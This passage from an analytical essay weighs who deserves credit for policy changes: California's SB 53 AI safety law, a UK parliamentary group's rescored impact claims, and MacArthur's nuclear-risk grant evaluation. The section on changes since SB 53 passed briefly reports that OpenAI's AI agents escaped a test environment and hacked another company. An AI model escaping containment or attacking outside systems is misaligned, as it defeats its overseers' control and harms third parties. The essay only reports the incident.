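In 2024, Wiener and two of the same sponsors got SB 1047 through the legislature without an expert report, and Newsom vetoed it. That is nearly a second case for comparison, but SB 1047 was also a much tougher bill, so it's impossible to tell from the veto whether the report or the weaker text made the difference in 2025. An evaluator would need at least the following facts.

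| Question | How the answer affects the shares | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Would Newsom have signed a similar bill without the experts' report? | If so, the experts weren't necessary | Staff advice to Newsom on both bills |
| Would Newsom have signed the version from before the September cuts? | If so, the cuts weakened the law without helping it to pass | Messages between the governor's office, Wiener's office and companies |
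| Could one sponsor have done the others' work? | If so, the sponsors resemble B and C in the third case; if not, the law may have needed all three | Early drafts, and accounts from Wiener's staff |
| Did Anthropic's support change anyone's position? | If not, its share is zero | Interviews with undecided legislators and the governor's staff |

The evaluator also has to choose which outcome to assign credit for. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, before California's SB 53 reached its final votes. If the outcome is that some US state regulates frontier AI, New York might have achieved it without California. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It may have inspired the law New York ended up with, but not the earlier bill.

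The choice of outcome also affects who belongs on the list. In the summer of 2025, Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported. If the moratorium would have stopped SB 53, the people who defeated it can claim some of the credit.

Nobody has published answers to the questions in the table, so any percentages of credit for SB 53 would be guesses. The public record supports weaker conclusions. Wiener and Newsom were very probably both necessary to the law that passed in 2025, the experts very likely influenced its contents, and opponents secured substantial cuts. The sponsors probably contributed, but the record doesn't show how much each added.

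### Changes since the law passed

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A state official said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The opponents' amendments may be part of the reason, because one of the September cuts had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An evaluator could check this by applying the bill's text from before the cuts to the attack.

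Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Encode's general counsel said, more cautiously, that the bill would have allowed the state to begin setting up mandatory audits. Both had campaigned for the bill, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

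California has added to the law without replacing it. One new statute creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop stronger rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting proposals include mandatory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Both resemble parts of SB 1047. As of early December 2026 the proposals are still only recommendations. If California adopts them, SB 1047's supporters may deserve some credit for developing the ideas, but the hacking incidents would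 be an obvious rival explanation for the timing.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state AI laws, and Wiener criticised the order in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

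Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and SB 53 remained in force. If Congress overrides it, the sponsors' gain from SB 53 could end after a year or two, unless the federal law keeps similar requirements. Groups that block an override could claim credit for keeping SB 53 in force, if Congress would otherwise have overridden it.

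## A UK group that rescored its own policy wins

A small British group has published its share of the credit for policy changes it worked on, and later lowered some of those shares. Nobody has published similar estimates for SB 53. The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations consists of MPs and peers who want the government to take more account of people not yet born. Parliament recognises such groups but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies often pay for a secretariat. Cambridge students founded this group in 2017 with support from CSER.

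Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, did most of the secretariat's work from March 2019 until early 2021. Brian and Hilton claimed two policy wins and scored each in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (2021). In December 2025, as he was leaving the group for good, Hilton revisited the scores in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, posted under the name weeatquince (2025).

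| Policy change | Scores in 2021 | Scores in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK commitment to review risk assessment | High impact, 85% attribution, 67% counterfactual | Medium impact, 50% attribution, 67% counterfactual (scored together with an earlier win, a House of Lords committee on risk) |
| Scottish plans for a Future Generations Commissioner | Medium impact, 95% attribution, 95% counterfactual | Low impact, 45% attribution, 95% counterfactual |

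The impact rating measures how far a change advances the organisation's long-term goals, whether or not those goals are good. Attribution is the organisation's percentage of the meaningful work outside actors did to bring about the change. The counterfactual score expresses the organisation's counterfactual impact as a probability.

Scoring attribution separately from counterfactual impact is a strength, but the attribution score covers only outside actors. The ministers and officials who made the decision get no share, so a group that did 85% of the outside work could deserve only a small part of the total credit. Unlike a Shapley value, the score measures each actor's share of the work rather than its effect on the outcome.

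### What the group claimed

In its first impact report, in 2020, the APPG for Future Generations put the cost of its first 15 months at £38,000 and admitted that it had not yet led to any concrete change in UK policy or law. The one success it claimed was that the House of Lords had agreed to set up a year-long committee on how the country assesses and plans for risks. The group said it had achieved this by working with Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, and 16 other members.

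The following year's main claim concerned the government's classified National Security Risk Assessment. Hilton and a colleague, Caroline Baylon, had written a paper on its weaknesses. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff emailed to say they would review the assessment's methodology and be in touch. In March 2021 the government publicly promised "to review our approach to risk assessment" in the Integrated Review. A deputy national security adviser also sent Hilton a letter of thanks.

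Brian and Hilton were unusually open about how they reached their 67% counterfactual score. Before writing the paper, they would have put the chance of the change happening anyway at under 10%. They raised it to about a third because success had come so easily, which suggested that officials might have been planning something similar.

In Scotland the group worked with Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and one of the group's vice-chairs. After attending one of the group's events, Whitford wanted a Scottish version of a Welsh law that protects future generations. The secretariat introduced Whitford to the Welsh commissioner, helped draft a party resolution and brought in charities to support it. The SNP's conference passed the resolution in November 2020, and the party's manifesto for the 2021 election promised a bill requiring public bodies to consider the long-term consequences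 of their decisions. The group's 2020 strategy had listed SNP consideration of such a bill as a target, so the group had chosen this measure of success in advance.

Running the group from June 2020 to June 2021 cost £63,500. Brian and Hilton claimed roughly one major policy win for every £35,000 spent, counting the Lords committee from the year before. The arithmetic is about right, since three wins for £101,500 over the two years comes to about £34,000 each. But the staff accepted low pay. The group had estimated that its first year would have cost about £80,000, rather than £38,000, if it had paid them what they could earn elsewhere. The £35,000 figure also gives the group full credit for every win. On Hilton's 2025 scores there were only two wins, neither with a high impact, at about £51,000 each. Adjusting for the counterfactual scores raises that to about £63,000 per win.

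The group also did not take credit for some changes it liked. In September 2021 the United Nations published *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed a special envoy for future generations and discussed existential risk. Brian and Hilton had spoken to UN staff that June but called their role "negligible", because they believed the UN would have done the same without them. They were also sceptical that they had influenced the UK's plans for a resilience strategy, although the plans echoed many of their ideas. Not claiming these changes makes their other claims more believable, but it doesn't show that 95% was the right number for Scotland.

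### What officials were already planning

Official records suggest that 67% was too high. On 13 July 2020, before the group published its paper, Earl Howe, the government's deputy leader in the Lords, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the Integrated Review would look at the risk assessment process (transcript in *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21*, 2020).

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which carried out the methodology review, was first approached about the work in November 2020, the same month as the email to Hilton. Its president gave that date to the UK's COVID-19 inquiry in McDonald (2023), *Witness Statement of Sir Jim McDonald FREng*. The Cabinet Office formally commissioned the academy on 12 February 2021, but Brian and Hilton date the commission to June 2021 and list it among the results that followed their paper. Officials had started at least part of the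 review before ministers promised it in March.

Some kind of review was also likely because officials produce the assessment every two years and have changed its methods over time (Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*), and the pandemic had just exposed its weaknesses. In February 2021 the government told a parliamentary committee that it was reviewing its whole approach to risk management, and gave COVID-19 and the Integrated Review as the reasons (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Biosecurity and national security* (2021)). That reply came after the email to Hilton, so it doesn't rule out the group's influence.

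The group could have influenced officials before it published anything. The APPG for Future Generations says most of the meetings behind the paper took place in 2019, before the pandemic, and the paper drew on evidence from current and former civil servants. But if those civil servants told Hilton what they already thought was wrong with the assessment, the paper would match the government's later plans even if it had no influence on them.

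The group may well have contributed, for example by giving reform-minded officials a cross-party paper to cite. But the case that the review wouldn't have happened without the group is weak, and a counterfactual score well below 50% would be easier to defend. The best check would be to find the first Cabinet Office note proposing a methodology review and see whether whoever wrote it had already read a draft of the paper.

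### What the thank-you letter shows

The deputy national security adviser told Hilton that his work had contributed to the Integrated Review. This is stronger evidence than ordinary politeness, because it came from a senior official in the relevant part of government. But the Integrated Review covered defence, diplomacy and aid as well as domestic risks, and reviewing risk assessment was only one of several priority actions in its plans for resilience (Resilience First, 2021).

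Brian and Hilton describe the letter without reproducing it, so readers can't tell whether it mentioned risk assessment. Like the invented think tank's letter, it should raise an evaluator's confidence only a little. A letter saying the team had no plans for a review until it read the paper would be far stronger evidence.

The email is more useful because it proves contact before the public commitment. But an official might send a similar email to any interested outsider about a review already under way. Brian and Hilton also cited the letter, the email and attendance at the paper's launch to support their 85% attribution score. All three are signs of government interest, but none shows how much of the outside work the group did.

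### Does an MP's work count as the group's?

Brian and Hilton gave the group 95% of the credit for the Scottish plans because they counted Whitford's work as the group's own. That is fair by definition, since an APPG is made up of parliamentarians. But this one had 108 members by June 2021, and if all their work for future generations counted, the group could claim credit for much that its staff had no part in.

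Donors were paying for the secretariat, so they needed a score for its work alone. If, for illustration, Whitford did three-quarters of the group's work on the resolution, a 95% share for the group would mean about 24% for the secretariat. A report could easily give both figures. It should also cover what Whitford would have done without help. As an SNP politician who already wanted a bill, Whitford might have found the Welsh commissioner without an introduction.

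The 95% also leaves only 5% for everyone else outside government, which is hard to reconcile with Brian and Hilton's own account. They thought the SNP had changed the bill's name from "Current and Future Generations" to "Sustainable Development" largely because of the charities. If the charities had that much influence, they probably did more than 5% of the work.

The Lords committee raises the same problem. Rees presented the proposal in July 2020, describing COVID-19 as a wake-up call and saying that 21 peers had expressed interest. He didn't mention the group, but politicians seldom credit the people who help them prepare. The secretariat may have suggested the idea, drafted the proposal or recruited supporters. But Rees had been writing about catastrophic risks for nearly two decades and might have proposed a committee anyway.

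According to Hansard's *Wednesday 29th July 2020* (2020), the Liaison Committee also had to choose two proposals from 24, although it expected to consider more later. The committee's chair, Lord McFall, called an inquiry into risk "highly pertinent given our current circumstances". The pandemic therefore probably helped Rees's proposal to win, and the group's counterfactual impact depends mostly on whether Rees would have made the proposal without the secretariat. If there was a 50% chance that he would have, and the proposal would have been just as persuasive, the group's counterfactual score would be 50%.

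Hilton's 2025 review dates the committee's confirmation to April 2020, but the House of Lords Liaison Committee did not shortlist the proposal until 17 June (*Decisions Document*, 2020), and the Lords agreed to it on 29 July. The mistake doesn't affect the scores, but it is a reason to check dates against official records even when the author was there.

### What happened to UK risk assessment

The engineers delivered their confidential report in September 2021, with 13 recommendations. They advised officials to consider several scenarios for each risk, give more weight to impact than to likelihood, and update assessments according to how fast each risk was changing. McDonald told the inquiry that the Cabinet Office had accepted the great majority of the recommendations in some form. The Royal Academy of Engineering later said that officials had used many of them in the 2021/22 assessment.

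Hilton found noticeable improvements in how the government identifies risks. It now looks five years ahead for some risks instead of two, and seems to rely less on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", both points the group's paper had raised. But the public version of the assessment still left out some very unlikely but extreme risks, such as supervolcanoes. Hilton saw little progress on accountability and no public change to the rules on spending for long-term resilience. Lowering the impact rating from high to medium was reasonable, and Hilton added a question mark because so much of the work is secret.

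Several organisations can claim some credit for this reform. Founders Pledge credits CLTR with contributing to the longer time horizon. The engineers had recommended using several scenarios, and the Lords committee made its own proposals in December 2021. In its 2022 reply to the committee, the UK Government said it had separately identified many of the same improvements through internal reviews and other reports. Governments often make such claims, but the dates of the methodology review support at least part of this one.

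### Should later work by others reduce earlier credit?

Hilton cut the UK attribution score to 50% because CLTR and others had worked to get the government to adopt recommendations. He cut the Scottish score from 95% to 45% because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021.

That adjustment is right if the outcome is a better risk assessment or a working commissioner, but wrong if it is the original promise, because nothing CLTR did in 2023 can change who persuaded the government in 2021. Credit for the promise should change only if new evidence emerges about what happened at the time, such as the approach to the engineers in November 2020.

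The 2025 scores mix the two outcomes. Hilton based the new impact and attribution scores on what had happened since the promises, but left the counterfactual scores at their 2021 levels. He noted that Scotland's 95% came from the old report, but gave no reason for keeping the UK's 67%.

The counterfactual score for actual reform should be lower than the score for the promise, because the reform might have happened without the promise. Suppose the 67% was right, and there was a 60% chance that CLTR, the engineers or the pandemic would have produced the same improvements without the 2021 promise. The group's counterfactual impact on the improvements would then be 67% × 40%, or about 27%.

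Hilton's own account suggests that others had a substantial chance of succeeding. The APPG lost its secretariat in early 2024, when Baylon, by then running it alone, had a family emergency. The group ceased to exist that March and held no more events until November 2025. Hilton had feared that its achievements would fade without follow-up, but found that other organisations had taken over the work. Although this was good for the policies, it is a reason to lower the counterfactual scores.

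Scoring the Lords committee and the risk assessment promise together adds to the confusion. Rees and a committee of peers were central to the first, and Cabinet Office officials to the second, so the group could easily have been necessary for the Lords committee but not for the promise. A joint score of 67% could also mean either that neither would have happened without the group or that at least one would not have. Separate rows for the committee, the promise and the later reforms would solve this.

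Even so, the revision is better than most advocates' reporting. Hilton publicly lowered four of the six 2021 scores, even though the review was partly for funders and he had reason to make his record look good. He criticises other groups for counting meetings and press mentions as impact, and recommends that advocates review their policy wins after five and ten years.

### The Scottish commissioner

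The group's claim was about plans for a commissioner, but the manifesto passage that Brian and Hilton quote promises only a duty on public bodies. As evidence of the plans, they cite the fact that Patrick Harvie, a Green politician who became a minister in August 2021, was responsible for appointing a commissioner. An evaluator should check whether the Greens already wanted one when they negotiated their way into government. If they did, much of the credit may belong to them. Scottish politicians also had a nearby model in Wales, which had passed its law in 2015. Harvie's role and the Welsh law make a 5% chance of the plans arising without the group look too low.

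The plans had made little progress by December 2025. According to Hilton's review, the Scottish Government consulted on a bill in 2023, and respondents favoured a long-term duty on public bodies but disagreed about whether a commissioner was needed. The government also proposed putting the wellbeing of people "now and in the future" at the centre of its National Performance Framework, which would encourage long-term thinking without legally requiring it. The Greens left the government in April 2024. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a separate bill, but Hilton thought it unlikely to pass before the May 2026 election.

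If Hilton was right, Boyack's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and its supporters would have had to start again. It is unclear whether the government formed after the election has revived the idea of a commissioner. If it has dropped the idea, the group could still claim a 95% counterfactual impact on the 2021 plans, but those plans would have achieved almost nothing, so anyone who quotes the 95% should also give the impact rating.

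### Outside assessments

Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommends the group to donors and lists its wins as a "track record of success". It gives no attribution or counterfactual scores, though the group had published its own scores. The wording is fairly careful, saying that the group "supported" Rees and Whitford. On risk assessment, it describes the paper and then notes that the government "has since committed" to a review, so readers have to infer the causal link from the order of events.

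Founders Pledge says that 32 parliamentarians attended the paper's launch. Brian and Hilton mention "over 32" in one ambiguous sentence, but their detailed list has 32 people in total, made up of 23 parliamentarians and nine officials and staff. This discrepancy suggests that Founders Pledge took its facts from the group without checking them closely.

Giving What We Can, which helps people choose charities, recommended the group based on Founders Pledge's evaluation. It also strengthened the claim, saying the group "created" the Lords committee. It later dropped the recommendation, but only because it had stopped relying on evaluators it had not investigated itself. Neither the endorsement nor its withdrawal is independent evidence about the group's influence.

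Nuño Sempere, who had earlier argued for Shapley values, reviewed the group in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). He relied mainly on its 2020 impact report, so he covered the Lords committee but not the 2021 claims. He accepted that the group "successfully lobbied" for the committee, but did not test whether Rees would have proposed it anyway. He was sure only that the group cost very little, about $40,000 for one full-time employee. He liked its work on building relationships in Parliament, but worried that a weak organisation might discourage someone from founding a better one.

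Sempere gave no numerical estimate of impact and warned readers not to base real decisions on the review. He also disclosed that an earlier review of 24 grants contained two significant mistakes. He was more open than Founders Pledge about how little evidence he had for his conclusion, though neither seems to have asked officials what changed their minds.

Brian and Hilton then quoted Sempere's praise in their 2021 report under the heading "Independent assessment". Sempere was independent of the group, but much of his information came from it. A donor who read the group's reports, Sempere's review and the two recommendations would have found four favourable accounts of the Lords committee, all of which could have been based on the secretariat's version of events.

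## How funders judge the advocates they pay for

Donors to the APPG for Future Generations had to rely mostly on the group's own accounts. A large funder can pay someone to interview officials and check its grantees' claims, but few funders publish the results. The fullest public example in this field comes from the MacArthur Foundation, a US grantmaker that had supported work on nuclear risk since the 1980s.

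In 2015 MacArthur started Nuclear Challenges, a time-limited programme to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which can fuel nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. Between October 2014 and June 2020 the foundation made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. The money paid for policy research, help for congressional offices, and unofficial talks between experts and former officials from rival countries. MacArthur expected this work to help stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, policies and norms that restrain nuclear weapons, by 2025. It hoped for a negotiated agreement on weapons materials by 2030.

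MacArthur hired ORS Impact, an evaluation consultancy, to judge progress towards those goals. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reports what ORS found.

### Whom the evaluators asked

ORS completed 146 interviews between May 2019 and May 2020. An annex on methods, MacArthur Foundation's *Measurement Approaches* (2021), gives the breakdown.

| Interviewees | Interviews | Main weakness |
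|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 87 | They had reason to overstate their influence in order to keep their funding |
| Fellows whom the programme had paid to work in Congress | 14 | They had reason to protect the fellowship |
| Current and former officials | 21 | Grantees had suggested most of them |
| Other experts | 24 | Some were former grantees, and some may have known little about the grants |

Grantees and fellows therefore gave about 69% of the interviews. Officials were better placed to say why governments had acted, but ORS reached only 21 of the 40 it had identified. None worked for a non-Western government, and the most senior were especially hard to reach. Grantees could decline to suggest an official if an interview might damage their relationship. That was reasonable, but it made ORS less likely to hear from officials who thought a grantee's work was useless.

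Foundation staff also reviewed the interview questions and helped choose the sample. ORS acknowledged most of these problems and tried to compensate with other evidence, including votes and bill sponsorship over six Congresses and the Twitter posts of members of Congress. These records show what politicians did and said, but seldom their reasons. ORS also surveyed all 118 individual grantees about the programme's long-term goals, and 53 replied.

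### Four policy changes

Gienapp and colleagues linked grantees to four policy actions, which they presented as the clearest examples and not as a complete list.

| Policy action | Support from people other than grantees | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The United States closed an unfinished plant in South Carolina that would have turned weapons plutonium into reactor fuel | Officials agreed that outside groups had shaped the debate | The projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion |
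| Congress funded research into running naval submarines on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons | Congressional staff confirmed grantees' influence | The research doesn't commit the Navy to changing fuel |
| Japan recognised that it needed to reduce its plutonium stock | Former US officials confirmed a grantee's influence | Most of the reactors meant to use the plutonium had been idle since the Fukushima disaster in 2011 |
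| Finland's regulator worked with a grantee on a tamper-proof record of buried nuclear waste | None reported | It was a technical pilot, and Finland had already begun work on the waste store |

The submarine research is the result least likely to have happened without the advocates. Naval officials resisted changing fuel, so the government was unlikely to have proposed the research itself. But the sums were small, at $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019.

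Closing the plant was a larger change, but the case that grantees influenced it is weaker. The project's cost had risen twentyfold, so it might well have ended without their criticism. But governments often keep paying for such projects, and grantees had spent years developing other ways to dispose of the plutonium, which may have made the project easier to cancel. The effect on nuclear risk is also unclear, because Congress later funded work to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site.

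ORS chose the four policy actions as illustrations and did not estimate how likely each was without the grants. Dividing $100.8 million by four, which gives about $25 million per action, would therefore mean little.

The fellowships raise the same problem as Horizon's AI placements. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. Gienapp and colleagues cautioned that these senators might have introduced the bills without a fellow. An evaluator could use ORS's records from earlier Congresses to check whether the same senators had introduced fewer nuclear bills before their fellows arrived.

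### No clear path to the main goals

ORS looked for a "line of sight" to the programme's goals, meaning a clear likelihood of reaching them, and concluded that progress so far gave none on the planned timetable. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons, but ORS couldn't link this to the grants. Meanwhile, the United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and had decided to leave a treaty allowing surveillance flights. Most of what grantees achieved on the nuclear regime eased its decline but didn't stop it.

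The world's stock of highly enriched uranium fell from an estimated 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 tonnes in 2019, while plutonium rose from 505 tonnes to 520. Both changes were within the uncertainty in the 2019 estimate, and ORS found no evidence that the grants had contributed to either.

A line of sight is a forecast of whether a programme will reach its goal, not a measure of how much the grants help. If $100 million in grants raised the chance of a global agreement from 2% to 4%, there would still be no clear path to an agreement, but the grants could be an excellent use of money. If governments had already settled on a treaty, the path would be clear even with no contribution from the grantees.

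### Three explanations for the limited progress

Gienapp and colleagues suggested that the political environment might have been too difficult, that their data might have been too weak to show the grantees' influence, or that the theory of change might have had gaps. They couldn't tell which explanation was right, or how much each mattered, because an evaluator would see little progress in all three cases.

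The evaluation had no obvious comparison that could separate the rival explanations. Donald Trump, whose administration distrusted multilateral agreements, was president for more than half the period, and MacArthur ran no similar programme under a friendlier president. ORS also treated its interviewees' different accounts as a "mosaic of truths", an approach better suited to helping a foundation learn than to testing one explanation against another.

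The explanations make some different predictions. If Trump's presidency was the main obstacle, diplomats should have been making good progress before he took office. But they had made very little progress towards a treaty to stop the production of weapons materials in the previous two decades. The South Carolina plant also closed during his presidency, so his administration did not block everything. Both facts suggest that the theory of change was at least part of the problem.

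If the data were too weak, interviews with senior decision-makers might reveal influence that ORS had missed. If the theory was wrong, governments should have made no more progress where grantees had informed officials and kept talks going than where they hadn't. ORS could have tested this by comparing progress across the programme's ten components, but they were so different that the result would have been only suggestive.

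### MacArthur's decision to leave

The MacArthur Foundation reviewed its nuclear security programme in late 2020. In February 2021 it announced that it would move to a final set of grants, according to its *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*. Managing director Valerie Chang said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the reason was the lack of a clear path to the programme's goal.

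ORS's findings didn't require that decision. Gienapp and colleagues thought reaching the goals would take a better political environment and a revised strategy, and listed opportunities such as disposing of Japan's plutonium. MacArthur has described their evaluation as one of several inputs and warned against using it to judge the wider nuclear field.

The Arms Control Association asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the board hadn't simply adopted more achievable goals. The association had a large stake in the answer, since MacArthur was providing $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget. The question was still fair, because missing one very ambitious goal is weak evidence that every other kind of nuclear grant would fail.

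Michael Krepon, an arms control expert whose work MacArthur had also supported, objected to the test itself. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that what doesn't happen matters as much as what does, and counted each year without terrible outcomes as a success for funders. He was right that a prevented disaster is hard to observe, but catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that the grants worked.

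MacArthur later gave a more favorable account of the evaluation, writing in *Nuclear Challenges* that ORS had found "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". ORS had reached a more modest conclusion, crediting grantees with good policy ideas, useful talks and incremental policy gains. But MacArthur repeated the finding about the line of sight in the same paragraph and published the full report, so readers can check its account.

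New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, lapsed on 5 February 2026 (The Nation, 2026). ORS had warned in 2020 that the treaty might not survive. ORS's doubts about the 2025 goal look justified, but the lapse was not a clean test of the original strategy, because MacArthur had abandoned it five years earlier.

### The final grants

MacArthur spent about $30 million on the final grants, which it called a capstone. ORS evaluated these too, and in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) it rated progress on four aims.

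| Aim | Grants | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | Some progress |
| Support established organisations | $12.8 million | Good progress |

On ORS's scale, "mixed" ranks above "some". Of the 62 interviews, 30 were with people who weren't grantees, a better balance than in 2020. But the ratings mostly measured the health of the nuclear field, including its staffing, research and finances, and very little of the evidence concerned government decisions. The top rating also seems generous, because although nearly half of the ten established organisations had found some replacement funding, most worried about how they would keep operating.

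Foundation staff learned that they should plan the end of a programme from the start and communicate it clearly. ORS concluded that MacArthur, by then the largest foundation left in the field, had stopped funding it at a "sensitive moment" of heightened global risk.

The change of aims fits a wider pattern. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) draws on more than 40 interviews with campaigners, researchers and funders. Several funders were frustrated that they couldn't shift policy but satisfied that they had brought in new voices and built partnerships. Those results may prove valuable later. But if a funder adopts them as goals after failing to change policy, its success rate can rise without its grants becoming more effective.

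Onderco also found that comprehensive evaluations of philanthropic funding are "remarkably scarce". Another exception, from the same consultancy, is ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), which assessed a seven-year programme after it had made its last grants.

### What catastrophic-risk funders disclose

Founders Pledge is fairly open about where its money goes. Its *2025 Impact Report* on the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gives the amount and purpose of each of that year's ten grants. Pacific Forum received $250,000 to start a dialogue between American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons. The largest grant was $400,000 for research and advocacy on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Another paid for a journalist's salary and about 14 news stories on AI.

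These are activities, and Founders Pledge credits none of the ten grants with changing a government's policy. That is reasonable for such recent grants, but the fund had also distributed about $1.9 million before 2025, and the report gives no results for those grants. Founders Pledge has described some results elsewhere, including Global Shield's work with Congress, but without the dates and documents an outsider would need to check them. It also calls one set of US-China talks among the most cost-effective ways to shape international conversations about extreme risks, but gives neither a cost-effectiveness estimate nor evidence that earlier talks changed a decision.

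Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, works on a much larger scale. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million in 2025 to AI safety research, security and building up the field, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It used to publish an in-depth account of most grants, but stopped doing so by default in September 2016, according to *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. Those accounts mainly gave the reasons for making a grant. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains what its AI policy grants were for, which would help an evaluator, but it doesn't evaluate them.

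In a discussion of how it follows up on grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it didn't expect clear, demonstrable effects from most of its policy and advocacy grants within the life of a single grant. It also gave a good example of how to report a success. It wrote that four animal welfare groups had used $3 million of its money in campaigns that won corporate pledges affecting about 225 million hens, but added that much or all of this success might have been inevitable after the first few pledges, which came before its funding.

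Open Philanthropy had begun to build an impact evaluation function by early 2019, according to its *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (2019). It is unclear how far that work has covered catastrophic-risk policy, and the funder may have unpublished internal reviews. No public assessment of its AI or biosecurity policy grants appears to be as detailed as MacArthur's.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, also runs a public fund for catastrophic risks. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* refers donors to an annual report on the fund's six grants in 2025, some of them for policy work. A report written so soon after the grants can explain why Longview chose them, but can't cover much of what they achieved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, explains how its recommenders divide the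 money and lists the recipients, amounts and general purposes of its grants, but its lists don't include results.

In 2023 Giving What We Can began its own investigations of the evaluators and funds whose advice it passes on to donors. The first round covered two catastrophic-risk funds, Longview's (then called the Longtermism Fund) and the Long-Term Future Fund, and Giving What We Can decided to recommend both. That round did not include Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. The reviewers looked mainly at how well the funds chose their grants, including the reasoning behind a sample of them. A favourable review is therefore some evidence of good judgment, but not evidence that the grants changed policy.

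### Choosing a grant and checking it later

Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* describes narrowing a long list of groups to those that work on important problems, share enough information, can use more money and have some evidence of past success. Founders Pledge then considers each group's counterfactual impact. These are sensible ways to choose a grant, but the funder still has to check afterwards whether its expectations were right.

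A good grant can fail, so one failure is weak evidence about a funder's judgment. If a funder makes twenty independent grants and correctly gives each a 10% chance of changing policy, there is a 12% chance that none will. With forty grants, that chance falls to about 1.5%, so if all forty failed, that would be strong evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. The funder can learn this only if it wrote down the probabilities beforehand and later checked every grant, including the ones it had lost interest in.

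GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, publishes "lookbacks" that compare what it expected from a grant with what it later found. A policy funder could do the same with rougher numbers. It could also track rejected applicants for comparison. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Founders Pledge helped to found, would have many rejected applicants to track, since it funded 12 of nearly 500 applications in its first round.

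### What funders stand to gain

Funders want their grants to look successful for some of the same reasons advocates do. A programme officer who recommended a grant looks better if it worked. A fund that raises money from the public, such as Founders Pledge's, which received $8.3 million from donors in 2025, also needs success stories. MacArthur is funded by its own endowment and had already decided to leave the field, but it still described its evaluation too generously.

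Evaluators have their own reasons to be tactful, because the funder pays them and may hire them again. This can affect how firmly they state a criticism or which questions they leave out, but it doesn't rule out honesty. ORS had worked with MacArthur's nuclear team for almost three years when it delivered an unwelcome conclusion in 2020.

US private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, so they may be reluctant to say that their money led to a new law. Their public reports may therefore understate their influence on legislation, even if they overstate their influence in general.

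### The case for keeping evaluations private

Some evidence is safe to collect only if nobody publishes it. MacArthur's grantees took part in unofficial talks with Iranians and North Koreans, and US officials sometimes passed on messages and questions through them. Publishing names could have closed the channel. Some grantees withheld information even from ORS to protect their relationships. Officials may also stop taking a think tank's calls if its success stories name them, particularly when a rival party or department is looking for signs of outside influence.

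Private evaluation can also be more honest, because a group may admit to its funder that a campaign failed if it knows that opponents and other donors won't read about it. MacArthur's grantees cooperated with an unusually open evaluation and then lost the programme, which could easily make grantees more cautious.

A funder that expects most of its impact to come from a few large successes has another reason to resist frequent public scoring of its grants. If one grant in twenty is expected to justify the rest, as the argument for judging a whole portfolio allows, most grants should look like failures. Groups that had to report visible results every year would be pushed towards small, safe requests that governments were likely to accept anyway.

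### The case for outside review

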